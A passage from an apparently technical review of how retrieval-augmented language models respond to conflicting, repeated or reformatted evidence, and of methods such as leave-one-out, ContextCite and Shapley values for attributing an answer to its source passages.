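The 11% figure does not measure how often a Twitter address changes GPT-4o's answers in ordinary use. Suppose a small model changes its answer on 50 of 1,000 ordinary pairs, a rate of 5%. On a test made only of those 50 pairs, it would change its answer every time. Other models would probably change their answers on some of the 50 too, but that would be little evidence of how they would do on the remaining 950.

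A second set, SIG_Trivial, shows how much the selection matters. It pairs trivia questions with web pages from Bing. Yang and colleagues sampled it without looking for failures, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed consistent on 87.5% of the style edits in SIG_Trivial, compared with 10.0% in SIG_Wiki.

On SIG_Wiki's metadata edits, however, Llama stayed consistent on 94% of pairs, even though these pairs were chosen because it had failed on them before. Yang and colleagues do not explain this. Many of the original answer changes may have happened by chance and not recurred when the model ran again.

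### Which of two conflicting pages convinces a model?

SURE compares two versions of one passage in separate prompts. An earlier paper, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), put two passages with opposite conclusions in the same prompt. GPT-4 wrote questions on which web pages disagree, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. The researchers searched Google for pages on each side and took the most relevant excerpt from each page, about 365 words on average.

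The reader model saw one excerpt for "yes" and one for "no", with an instruction to use only that text, and had to choose. An excerpt's win rate is the share of these contests in which the model's answer agrees with it:

win rate = (contests in which the model gives the excerpt's answer) / (all contests with that excerpt)

If an excerpt is paired with six opposing excerpts, each in both orders, it is tested twelve times. If it wins nine, its win rate is 75%. Wan and colleagues used both orders because models can favor an excerpt for its position, and they required at least five opposing excerpts for each one.

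They tested five models, including LLaMA-2 and GPT-4. For every model except GPT-4, answers matched an excerpt much more often when its vector was close to the question's vector. Sharing a phrase with the question also helped, but less. Readability and the number of different words made no clear difference.

Similar excerpts may have had better arguments, so Wan and colleagues also edited the "yes" excerpts. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Compared with the control, adding scientific references or information, or making the tone more objective, had no effect or lowered the win rate. Edits that increased relevance raised it substantially. One of these edits only added a sentence at the start that said the text was about the question and then repeated the question.

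Another relevance edit added a sentence that made the excerpt's conclusion obvious. This edit may also change the excerpt's content, because it could state a claim that the original only implied. The introductory sentence is better evidence of a spurious cue, since it gives no reason to answer yes.

### Is it a fault to ignore references?

People use references and a neutral tone to judge whether a page is credible. A model that ignores both and responds to repeated keywords can easily favor a poor page over a careful one. Website owners could exploit this by repeating keywords on their pages.

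But it may have been sensible for the models to ignore the references. A language model had added them, the models being tested could not look them up, and rewriting a claim with citations does not make it more likely to be true. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the models ignored good evidence. A fairer test would provide the cited text and compare references that support the claim with references that do not.

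Some of the conflicts also disappear on closer reading. On whether coral snakes live in Africa, one page covers both Old World and New World species, while the other describes only where they live in the United States. Whether Florida panthers are close to extinction depends on the date. References cannot settle these cases, because the questions need to be more precise.

Wan and colleagues leave open how much judgment a model should exercise. People disagree about which sites are credible, and some may not want a model to choose for them. It is easier to criticize a model for changing its choice in response to the introductory sentence, because that sentence isn't a good reason to do so by anyone's standard of credibility.

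### Repeating and rewording a statement

A model can also be more likely to accept a claim if the text repeats it. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, tested this with statements that contradicted a model's memory, as Passage D does for a reader that knows the true date. The model had to choose between the answer from memory, the answer in the text and "uncertain".

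The table gives the percentage of Natural Questions items on which each model chose the answer in the text.

| Model | One sentence | The same sentence three times | One sentence and two rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.8 | 93.2 | 96.7 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 96.9 | 97.2 | 98.6 |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | 59.9 | 76.1 | 83.3 |
| ChatGPT | 75.2 | 72.8 | 86.8 |
| GPT-4 | 48.0 | 80.9 | 87.3 |
| Claude 3.5 | 56.4 | 88.2 | 93.1 |

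GPT-4 accepted a statement less than half the time when it appeared once, but 87.3% of the time when two rewordings followed, even though the rewordings added no evidence. Adding detail had less effect. On a slightly smaller set of questions, three sentences that included new details raised GPT-4's acceptance only from 49.2% to 58.6%.

The increase from repetition is hard to justify. One clear sentence should be enough for a model that is meant to use only the supplied text, and a model that is meant to judge whether the text is true has little reason to believe a sentence more the third time it appears. The effect could also occur in ordinary retrieval, where several pages may copy one press release and then appear together in the prompt.

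Li and colleagues also measured how firmly a model held its remembered answer. They asked each question in seven different wordings, without any text, and grouped the replies that agreed. If n is the number of wordings and Nᵢ is the number of replies in group i, then

memory strength = Σᵢ (Nᵢ/n) log(Nᵢ/n)

If all seven replies match, the score is 0, the highest possible. If six match and one differs, it is about −0.41, and if all seven differ, it is about −1.95.

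All six models kept their remembered answer more often as memory strength increased. In SURE, whether Mistral had the answer in memory made little difference. The results may differ because the statements in Li and colleagues' test always contradicted the model's memory, while SURE's answer-bearing passages usually agreed with a correct memory. A strong memory may make a model less likely to accept a new fact without making its answers more consistent when the format changes.

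### Source records, independent reports and order

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested whether a model that can identify the better of two conflicting sources also follows that source. They wrote 500 fictional scenarios in which sources disagree about details such as an object's location or someone's assignment, and ran thirteen systems on them.

In a version with the Tarn Bridge, one inspector might say that the bridge is open today and another that it is closed. Trusted checks show that 7 of the first inspector's last 8 reports were right, but only 4 of the second's. The model reads this and says whether the bridge is open. It then gets the same scenario with the two records exchanged. If B is the state that the second source reports, the effect of the exchange is

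Δ = P(model chooses B | B's source has the better record) − P(model chooses B | A's source has the better record)

A separate prompt tests whether the model can identify the source with the better record, to catch cases where it fails the first test only because it misread the numbers.

The other tests change one thing at a time in the same way:

- *Independence* compares reports that rest on separate evidence with reports that go back to one shared record.
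- *Event time* makes one of the reported events happen later.
- *Text order* changes which report comes first in the prompt.

The table shows results for seven of the systems on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The first column is a percentage, and the others are changes in percentage points. A negative number for text order means the model favored the report that came last.

| Model | Identifies the better source | Exchanging records | Independence | Event time | Text order |
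|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 44.2 | −8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2 | 0.7 | 8.7 | 52.3 | −43.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 | 70.2 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 | 55.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 | 18.3 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0 | 88.3 | 26.9 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.7 | 99.8 | −0.2 |

All seven models could identify the source with the better record, but the record affected their answers to very different degrees. Swapping the records never changed Qwen3.8-27B's choice and always changed GPT-6 Sol's.

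Zhang and colleagues do not mark either response as correct, because the evidence leaves the dispute open. Under simple assumptions, though, one response is better. Suppose the inspectors' records are their true chances of being right, 0.875 and 0.5, and nothing else favors either report. When they disagree, the probability that the first is right is

(0.875 × 0.5) / (0.875 × 0.5 + 0.125 × 0.5) = 0.875

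Choosing the inspector with the better record is always the best guess, so swapping the inspectors' records should reverse every choice. A model that changes few of its choices is failing to use useful evidence.

Identifying the better source is also easier than understanding the records. When both sources had the same record, Qwen3.5-27B never identified them as equal. In a related test, it got both exact counts right only 54.5% of the time.

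The results on independence depend on how the reports are arranged, so a single score for "use of independent evidence" would be misleading. Repeating a report changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 2.0 points, and having a second speaker pass on the same evidence changed them by another 5.7. Giving that speaker separate evidence changed them by 58.7 points. This response is sensible because a second observation provides more evidence than a copy. GPT-6 Sol's choices changed by 42.3 points in this test, but by only 0.7 in the independence test in the table.

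A model's answer can reasonably depend on when events happened, because a later event may replace an earlier one. Dependence on the order in which the reports appear in the text is harder to justify, yet InternVL3.5-14B favored the first report by 39.4 points and Qwen3.5-27B favored the last by 43.7 points.

When a trusted record stated the answer, these differences mostly disappeared, and all seven models in the table were right at least 96.8% of the time.

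Zhang and colleagues also changed the prompts for three Qwen models without adding facts about the dispute. Restating the relevant facts in plain prose raised Qwen3.5-27B's response to the records from 1.0 to 25.6 points. A table-like layout of the same facts made no clear further difference, but adding a rule for weighing evidence raised the response to 64.4 points. The response of the smaller Qwen3.5-9B never exceeded 0.6 points. Adding irrelevant material of similar length cut Qwen3.5-27B's text-order effect from 41.8 to 16.0 points, so order effects can change a lot for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

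The scenarios give each source's record in exact numbers, which web pages rarely do. On a real page, a reader would have to infer reliability from cues such as the publisher's name, and the experiment doesn't test whether models can do that.

### A wrong answer earlier in the conversation

The words around the passages can affect a model's answer even when the passages stay the same. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) recorded a wrong answer that a model had given without any retrieved text, then put that answer in the conversation as a hint before the model answered the question again with evidence.

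In a small test with nine questions and five models, each prompt included an excerpt that either settled the question or was on topic but didn't contain the answer. Some prompts also included a hint, worded like a cautious guess from the model itself. When the excerpt didn't contain the answer, Nemotron, an open model from Nvidia, repeated the hint in 10 of 18 replies. When the excerpt settled the question, none of the 180 replies from the five models gave the hinted answer, although only half of those prompts contained the hint. In a follow-up with more questions, one of 132 such replies gave the hinted answer, and the question was ambiguous.

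A larger test, with 709 questions and four models, found that a hint can still mislead a model when the text settles the answer. The evidence was up to 3,000 words long and included the correct answer. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed with a stronger hint, compared with the same evidence without a hint.

| Model | The model's own earlier answer, stated confidently | A user who insists and asks for confirmation |
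|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.0 | −3.5 |
| Nemotron | −16.1 | −32.9 |
| Gemma | −1.1 | −2.4 |
| gpt-oss | −2.0 | −12.6 |

The small test used a cautious hint and short excerpts that another model had reviewed to make sure they settled the question. In the larger test, the answer could be anywhere in a long text, and the text might not contain every step needed to reach it. Nemotron gave the hinted answer 7.5% of the time in the larger test, even when the hint was cautious. The results suggest that decisive evidence greatly weakens a hint, though the size of the effect depends on the model and on how clearly the text settles the question.

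A model could lose accuracy by abstaining as well as by agreeing with the user. When the user insisted on a false claim and asked gpt-oss to confirm it, the model repeated the wrong answer in 4.7% of replies, while its abstentions rose from 0.4% to 8.3%. Some of these abstentions may have been refusals to confirm the claim.

Pagadala and colleagues also found that a scoring error can look like a surface effect. In one trial, a small model gave 800 correct answers, 400 without a hint and 400 with one, but the scorer marked only 154 of the first group and none of the second as correct. It had rejected every answer that ended with a source marker, and the hint changed how often the model added one. SURE avoids this error because it accepts any reply that contains the right answer.

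### Do these effects matter in real search results?

Most of these experiments use edited or invented text, which may make a cue stronger or more common than it is in practice. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2025) examined this in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, using DRUID, a dataset that pairs real claims with evidence retrieved from the web. They found that artificial datasets exaggerated passage properties that are rare in real retrieved text, and so overstated how strongly models respond to the text. In DRUID, no single property of a passage explained much about how far a model relied on that passage.

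This is consistent with SURE, because an edit can change 15% of a model's answers in a controlled comparison even if the same property predicts little across real pages, which also differ in content, length, style and source. SURE's lose rate for HTML is useful to someone deciding whether to convert a collection to HTML, but it is a poor guide to how many of an existing system's errors come from HTML, which also depends on how many pages use it and what else is wrong with them.

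## How can we tell which passages an answer depended on?

Editing passages shows how a model behaves over hundreds of questions, but someone who gets a single answer from a working system needs to know which passages that answer depended on. The prompt may have contained ten or twenty passages, and the answer may have depended on one, several, or none of them. Many systems print citations beside their statements, so these are the natural place to look first.

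### Citations can be correct without being faithful

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, separate two properties of a citation. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. Suppose a model says that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page that says so. The citation is correct, but the model may have had the answer in its weights and then picked a page that agreed with it. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization, and the user sees the same text whether or not it happened.

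A test therefore has to change the input. Wallat and colleagues reason that if irrelevant text is added to the prompt and the answer stays the same, a faithful citation should stay the same too. They tested this on Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. With Cohere's prompt, the model picks the relevant documents and the ones to cite, writes the answer without citations, and then rewrites it with citations.

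For questions from Natural Questions, the researchers took a phrase that the model had backed with a citation, added it to the end of a different document, and ran the question again. Most of these phrases were two to four tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), such as "Emperor Penguin". This is like adding only "1931" to the end of Passage B. The passage would still not include what happened that year.

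| Document with the pasted phrase | How often the model now cited it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| One the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| One the model had cited for something else | 55% |

According to the paper's abstract, "up to 57% of the citations" lack faithfulness. The 57% is the share of one kind of edited document that Command-R+ cited in a test built to provoke such citations. The experiment did not measure what share of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful.

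The test is also better evidence of where the citation came from than of where the answer did. The document the model first cited was still in the prompt, so the model may have read the answer there and then matched the phrase to an extra document. Matching words is a poor way to choose citations, but it doesn't prove that the model answered from its weights. Wallat and colleagues tested one model from 2024, and newer models may cite more carefully.

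### The leave-one-out score

A more direct method is to remove a passage and measure how much less likely the answer becomes. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) use the term "context attribution" for the general task of scoring each part of the supplied text by its effect on the answer.

Let Q be the question, C the supplied passages and R the answer that the model gave. A language model produces R token by token, so the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

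p(R | Q, C) = p(r₁ | Q, C) × p(r₂ | Q, C, r₁) × …

Removing passage i changes each of these factors. Dividing the old product by the new one shows how many times less likely the answer has become, and taking the logarithm turns the division into a subtraction. This gives the leave-one-out score, as Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, write it:

τᵢ = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without passage i)

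As a made-up example, suppose a prompt contains Passage A, Passage B and the passage about cheese, and the model answers "1931".

| Passage removed | Probability of "1931" | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | |
| A | 0.15 | 1.79 |
| B | 0.92 | −0.02 |
| Cheese | 0.90 | 0 |

The answer is six times less likely without A. The score for B is slightly negative because B made the right answer a little less likely.

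After removing each passage, the researcher computes the probability that the model would still give its original answer, instead of generating a new one. This is faster and keeps chance differences in wording from affecting the result, but it requires access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

The fixed answer can also be wrong. If a model replies that the bridge opened in 1978, removing Passage B will make that reply much less likely, so B gets a high score. But no passage supports the reply, because B doesn't give 1978 as the opening date. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call the search for passages that caused an answer contributive attribution, which is what an engineer tracing an error needs. They call the search for passages that support an answer corroborative attribution, which is what a doctor checking a dose needs.

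### Scoring long prompts with fewer runs

Leave-one-out needs one run of the model for each part of the text, plus one for the full prompt. A prompt with 98 sentences takes 99 runs. ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose, removes many sentences at once:

1. Keep each sentence with probability one half and drop the others.
2. Compute the probability p of the original answer from what remains, and convert it to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)).
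3. Repeat this with other random selections.
4. Fit the formula b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d to the log-odds, where vᵢ is 1 if sentence i stayed and 0 if it didn't.

The weight wᵢ is the score of sentence i. The method uses log-odds because a sum of weights can go below 0 or above 1, while a probability can't.

In one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 32 random selections were enough to estimate weights for 98 sentences. Ordinary fitting could not find 98 weights from 32 results, so they use LASSO, a fitting method that penalizes large weights and sets most of them to zero. They found that a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, so LASSO suits the data.

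Researchers can also check ContextCite's weights on new random selections of sentences that were not used to fit them. They add up the weights of the sentences that remain and compare this prediction with the model's actual probability. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measure both the size of the errors and how well the predicted order of the results matches the real order. A simple sum works well in cases like the example with 98 sentences, where two sentences accounted for most of the effect and removing both lowered the log-odds by about the sum of their separate effects.

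AttriBoT keeps the leave-one-out score and makes it cheaper to compute. It combines several shortcuts:

- *Caching.* A model processes text from left to right, so everything before the removed passage gives the same intermediate results as before. Reusing them saves about half the computation in theory and made the method 1.6 times faster in practice.
- *Grouping.* The method first removes whole paragraphs, keeps the few with the highest scores, and then scores only the sentences in those.
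- *Smaller models.* A small model from the same family computes the probability of the large model's answer. On HotpotQA, scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those of the 70-billion-parameter one, and even a 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.88.

Together these made the calculation more than 300 times faster, and scoring an answer then took about a thirtieth of the time needed to write it. Small models usually store fewer facts, so a small model may need a passage whose content the large model already has in its weights. An average correlation could hide this possible weakness.

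Another approach takes the scores from the model's attention weights, which set how much the processing of one token draws on each earlier token. A model computes these weights in hundreds of parallel units called heads. Averaging over all the heads gives good scores for some models and poor ones for others. In an example from *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), a model reported the distances of a kicker's three field goals. One head put high weight on exactly those three distances in the text, while others put high weight on seemingly unrelated words.

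Their method, AT2, therefore learns how much to rely on each head. It removes random parts of the text in 2,000 training examples, 32 times each, and finds the combination of heads that best predicts the effects. These 64,000 runs are needed only once per model. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half as long as a single run, and the scores were about as good as those from methods that repeat the removals for every answer. People also use such scores to choose which passages to keep, but the scores can't be more reliable than the removals they are based on.

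### When two passages hold the same answer

Suppose two passages each state that the Tarn Bridge opened in 1931. The model gives "1931" a probability of 0.90 with both passages, 0.88 with either one alone and 0.10 with neither. The leave-one-out score of each passage is

log(0.90 / 0.88) ≈ 0.02

and the effect of removing both is

log(0.90 / 0.10) ≈ 2.20

Each passage looks almost useless, although together they make the answer nine times as likely.

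The Shapley value divides a joint effect among the contributors. To compute it, we add the passages one at a time in every possible order and average what each one contributes. Here there are only two orders. The passage that comes first raises the log-probability by log(0.88 / 0.10) ≈ 2.17, and the one that comes second adds only 0.02. Each passage comes first once and second once, so each gets (2.17 + 0.02) / 2 ≈ 1.10. The two shares add up to the joint effect of 2.20.

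The computation needed for exact Shapley values grows quickly with the number of passages. Ten passages have more than 3.6 million possible orders and form 1,024 different sets, each of which needs a run of the model, so practical methods use samples. Each passage's share also shrinks as the number of copies grows. If five passages contributed equally to a joint effect of 2.20, each would get 0.44, and a fixed cut-off of 0.5 would reject them all.

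ContextCite can handle this case better than leave-one-out because some of its random selections drop both passages. Fitting its formula to all four combinations, without the LASSO penalty, gives each passage a weight of 2.20 in log-odds. But the formula assumes that the passages' effects add up, which they don't here, so it predicts a probability of 0.73 instead of the true 0.88 with one passage, and 0.23 instead of the true 0.10 with neither. Measuring the size of these errors would reveal the poor fit, but checking only the order of the predictions would not, because they are still highest with both passages and lowest with neither.

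None of these scores can show which passage the model used. It may have combined the two, or it may have used only the first and would have used the second if the first had been missing. The probabilities could be the same in both cases. A Shapley share of 1.10 is a reasonable way to divide the credit, but it is not evidence that the model used both passages equally.

AttriBoT's grouping also assumes that a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. This held well in HotpotQA, with a correlation of 0.97. But if the two statements of the date were in one paragraph, the paragraph would score 2.20 and its sentences 0.02 each, so the method would keep the right paragraph and then find nothing important in it.

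### Can leave-one-out find the answer among close distractors?

To check an attribution method, researchers need cases in which they already know what the model used. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, preprint, August 2026) approximates this with constructed prompts. Each prompt contains two passages that give different correct answers to a question with several answers. The rest is padding from either unrelated searches or the search for the same question. The same-question padding is on topic but contains none of the accepted answers.

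They then compared leave-one-out with two scores that use only the question and the passage: BM25, which counts the words they share, and the similarity of their vectors. They measured each method by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen answer-bearing passage scores higher than a randomly chosen padding passage. The AUC is 1 for a perfect method and 0.5 for guessing.

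| Padding | Passages in the prompt | BM25 | Vector similarity | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 24 | near 1.0 | near 1.0 | 0.829 |
| Same question | 3 | 0.444 | 0.484 | 0.876 |

With unrelated padding, the simple scores looked almost perfect and leave-one-out looked worse. With same-question padding, the simple scores did no better than guessing. The two rows also differ in the number of passages, but this doesn't explain why leave-one-out still worked, since it reached 0.824 with 24 passages and same-question padding.

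The collapse of BM25 and vector similarity is unsurprising. Both compare a passage with the question without using the answer, so they cannot show what the model did with the passage. They succeed with unrelated padding because off-topic passages are easy to reject. If a test of attribution offers only off-topic passages as wrong choices, it mostly measures whether a method can recognize the topic.

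The evidence that leave-one-out identifies use is weaker than the table suggests, because the test measures how well a method finds answer-bearing passages, whether or not the model used them. The researchers identified these passages by searching the text for the accepted answers, so a program that repeated the search would get a perfect AUC without running the model. A model may also have used only one of the two passages, or already known the answer. Leave-one-out would then correctly give an answer-bearing passage a low score, but the test would count this as an error. The AUC of 0.876 could therefore overstate or understate how well the method detects use.

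To turn the scores into yes-or-no decisions, the researchers chose a cut-off that only 5% of unrelated passages exceeded, then applied it to same-question passages without an answer. The share above the cut-off stayed close to 5% when the answer text was held fixed, but rose to as much as 37% when the model wrote its answers freely. Some of these high scores may be correct, because a free answer can include more than the requested fact. It might add that the council closed the bridge to lorries in 1978, and removing Passage B would then rightly lower the answer's probability. But people who use these systems get free answers, so they can't assume that a high-scoring passage contains the requested fact.

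The preprint also includes a harder test in which the padding repeats the answers, and it measures the share of available answers that the top-ranked passages cover together. Leave-one-out covered 79.2%, 14.4 percentage points more than a random ranking. ContextCite beat the random ranking by 10.5 points, and BM25 did no better than random. Leave-one-out thus handles duplicates better than the Tarn Bridge example suggests, perhaps because real passages rarely support an answer equally well.

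Liu and colleagues' experiments support the claim that leave-one-out is much better than similarity to the question at picking out answer-bearing passages from close distractors. They do not justify describing the results as an "absolute methodological rule" or saying that relevance scores fail "catastrophically", as the paper does. The main tests used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and only about a fifth of the questions in one dataset and a third in the other had enough suitable passages for the constructed prompts. When a language model judged which documents supported an answer, leave-one-out and an embedding-similarity score agreed with it about equally well overall, although leave-one-out was better at identifying the main source.

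The paper's "dilution law" has a similar problem. In one group of prompts with little repetition, the share of passages that counted as used fell from 57.5% with two passages to 16.4% with 24. That is about 1.2 passages out of two and 3.9 out of 24, so the model used more passages in the longer prompts. The share should fall if most of the added passages were of little use.

### What if the model already knew the answer?

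If a model already knows what a passage says, the passage can get a low leave-one-out score, just as it can when the context contains a duplicate. Suppose a model gives "1931" a probability of 0.85 from the question alone and 0.90 with Passage A. The leave-one-out score of A is log(0.90 / 0.85) ≈ 0.06. For a model that goes from 0.10 to 0.90 with the same passage, the score is 2.20. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, point out that a low score can therefore mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that the model already knew what it says. A system that drops low-scoring passages could discard the evidence a user needs to check the answer.

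A passage can also score high by helping the model recall a fact stored in its weights. Suppose the model gives "1931" a probability of 0.50 from the question alone and 0.80 after reading Passage B, because the passage's details about the bridge help it recall the date. B then scores 0.47, although it doesn't contain the date. Joren and colleagues' finding that models sometimes answer correctly only when given insufficient text suggests that this can happen. A high score therefore shows that a passage affected the answer, but not that it supplied the fact.

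Trinh and colleagues tested four attribution methods, including ContextCite and AttriBoT, on models before and after further training that put the relevant knowledge into their weights. They used rank-biased overlap to compare each method's rankings of the passages before and after this training. The measure is 1 for identical rankings and, in their version, depends mostly on the top few places, so swapping only the top two passages lowers it to 0.5. For Llama 3 8B, the four methods scored between 0.36 and 0.43, while two random rankings of six passages would average about 0.33.

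Trinh and colleagues consider this a failure, because a passage that supports the answer should keep its score whatever the model has learned. This requirement makes sense for choosing passages to show a user. But training may well have changed what the model depends on, and a measure of dependence should then change too. By the definition of a used feature, a passage was not used if removing it makes no difference, even if it states the answer. The scores could therefore still be accurate as a measure of use, even though they are unreliable as a measure of support.

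The researchers also tested whether the methods could distinguish what the model already knew from what it took from the passages. They created 1,987 cybersecurity questions, each with three passages from text the model had trained on and three from text it had not. They then used the attribution scores to label the passages, assuming that the model probably already knew the content of a relevant passage that had little effect. None of the methods could reliably separate the two kinds of passage, which makes sense because a low score can also result from irrelevance or a duplicate elsewhere in the prompt.

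Comparing accuracy under different inputs gives more information than a single removal. Trinh and colleagues measure how much of the benefit of the full text remains when a model sees only the top-ranked passage, and how much is lost when only that passage is removed. For Llama 3 8B, the passage ranked first by a method called TokenShapley recovered 46% of the benefit on its own, but removing it lost only 6%. The passage was often sufficient to answer the question but rarely necessary, a pattern that duplicate passages produce.

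### How much of the benefit of the evidence does a model recover?

Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, applies this kind of comparison to a whole set of questions. The same model answers the same questions under four conditions:

- *No evidence*: the question alone, as in a closed-book test.
- *Full context*: the complete source text, with the evidence somewhere in it.
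- *Retrieved evidence*: only the passages that a retriever selects.
- *Oracle evidence*: only the passages that human annotators marked as necessary.

If S is the average answer score in a condition, then the share of the available benefit that a model recovers in condition c is

recovered share = (S_c − S_none) / (S_oracle − S_none)

Two models with the same accuracy can gain very different amounts from retrieved text. Suppose both score 0.60 with retrieved passages and 0.80 with oracle evidence, but without evidence one scores 0.10 and the other 0.50. Retrieval raises the first model's score by 0.50 out of a possible 0.70 (71%), and the second's by 0.10 out of a possible 0.30 (33%).

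The formula isn't meaningful when the model does no better with oracle evidence than with no evidence, for example because it already knows the answers. Xia marks such groups of questions as invalid and reports ordinary scores beside the recovered share. The share can also be above 100%, since annotators may leave out a neighboring sentence that helps the model.

Xia tested five open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters and collected 18,000 answers. On artificial questions, the models benefited less from the evidence when it was buried in a long text than when they saw it alone. On questions adapted from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia pages, the models did better with the full text than with retrieved passages. Better retrieval narrowed some of the gaps but didn't reverse the overall result. One likely reason is that these questions can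 become unanswerable if the retriever misses a single page, while the full text always contains every page.

These results are a reason not to assume that a short list of retrieved passages is always easier to use than a long document. They apply to the retrievers and text lengths in the study, and a better retriever or a much longer document could change the outcome. Xia also says the protocol measures behavior, not the computation behind an answer. It measures how much a set of answers improved with the evidence but does not identify which passage produced any one of them.

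### The right passage for the wrong reason

Removing a passage takes away its facts, wording, format and topic together, so a high leave-one-out score for Passage A is compatible with several ways of reading it. For example, suppose three of the imaginary readers from earlier are given A as the only passage in the prompt, and none of them already knows the date.

| Change to Passage A | Uses the stated opening date | Takes the only year | Uses the stated date, but only in prose |
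|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the passage | Loses the answer | Loses the answer | Loses the answer |
| Change 1931 to 1954 | 1954 | 1954 | 1954 |
| Change "opened" to "closed" | Abstains | 1931 | Abstains |
| Turn the prose into JSON | 1931 | 1931 | Abstains |

All three depend on A, so removal can't distinguish them, and neither can a Shapley value or a recovered share. Scoring single words helps a little. Deleting "opened" might expose the reader that takes the only year, but it also breaks the sentence, and a model may react to that instead of the missing fact. Content and surface edits avoid this problem because they keep the passage readable and change one thing at a time.

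Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) made one content edit into a standard test in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer, usually a name, a place or a date, with another one. The change that turns Passage A into Passage D is an edit of this kind. To measure how often a model gives the original answer instead of the substitute, Longpre and colleagues use a memorization ratio:

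memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

Suppose a model gives the original answer for 20 of 100 edited passages, the substitute for 60 and something else for 20. The ratio is 20/80, or 25%, because it counts only the original and substitute answers. A model that often abstains or makes unrelated mistakes can therefore still have a low ratio.

Neeman and colleagues built their altered passages in the same way, and Setiawan's 2026 study of small models planted similar false answers. About a quarter of all replies in that study repeated the planted answer. A model can hardly have taken an invented answer from its weights, so these replies show that it used the passage, which removal could not show.

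Substitution has limits too. As the table shows, the reader that takes the only year passes the test. A substitute can also clash with the rest of the text. If Passage A said that the ferry made its last trip in 1931, changing only the opening date to 1954 would leave the lake without a crossing for 23 years, and a model that takes the whole passage into account might not answer 1954. The editor also has to change every copy of the answer. Otherwise, a model that keeps answering 1931 may be correctly using another passage.

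## Does a relevance signal inside the model drive its answer?

Changing a date in a passage from 1931 to 1954 shows whether a model's answer depends on that date, but not how the model gets from the date to the answer. With an open model, researchers can also examine the numbers it computes between reading the passage and answering. Some of those numbers may indicate that the passage is relevant. This signal could reflect whether the passage contains the answer or only whether it is on topic, and the model may or may not use the signal when it answers.

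### Reading relevance with a linear probe

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer updates a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. The activation at the last token of the prompt is especially informative because the model uses it to choose the first token of its reply.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these vectors. For an activation h, it computes

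score = w · h + b

Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that relevant passages get positive scores and irrelevant ones get negative scores. The language model stays the same.

Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 if the passage is about the Tarn Bridge, and the second is 1 if it gives an opening date. Passage A is (1, 1), Passage B is (1, 0) and the passage about cheese is (0, 0). A probe trained only on passages like A and the cheese passage can classify them all correctly from either number. A common training method would weight the two equally, with w = (1, 1) and b = −1. A then scores 1, the cheese passage scores −1, and B scores 0, exactly on the boundary. We can't predict what the probe would do with B from its perfect accuracy on the training data.

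A probe's high accuracy also doesn't show that the model uses the property the probe detects. A probe might reliably detect that Passage C is in JSON, even in a model whose answers never depend on format.

In *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal*, Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues (2026) probed six models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model a query, a passage and an instruction to grade the passage's relevance. They trained one probe per layer on the vector at the last token of the prompt. Most of their labels came from TREC's 2020 passage task, which has 54 queries and 11,386 judged passages with grades from 0 to 3.

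They put all the passages for a query in the same data split, so they tested each probe only on queries it hadn't seen in training. Otherwise, a probe could learn that most of a query's passages are relevant and score well just by recognizing the query.

Probes did worst on the early layers and best on the middle-to-late or late ones. To compare the probes with the models' own grades, Bernardelle and colleagues used Cohen's κ, which corrects agreement for chance:

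κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, if a probe and the assessors each call 30% of passages relevant, they would agree on 58% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. The table gives each probe's and each model's κ with the assessors, at two cut-offs for "relevant".

| Model | Grade 1 or higher: probe | Grade 1 or higher: model | Grade 2 or higher: probe | Grade 2 or higher: model |
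|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.354 | 0.381 | 0.272 | 0.333 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.344 | 0.321 | 0.298 | 0.353 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.364 | 0.306 | 0.324 | 0.375 |
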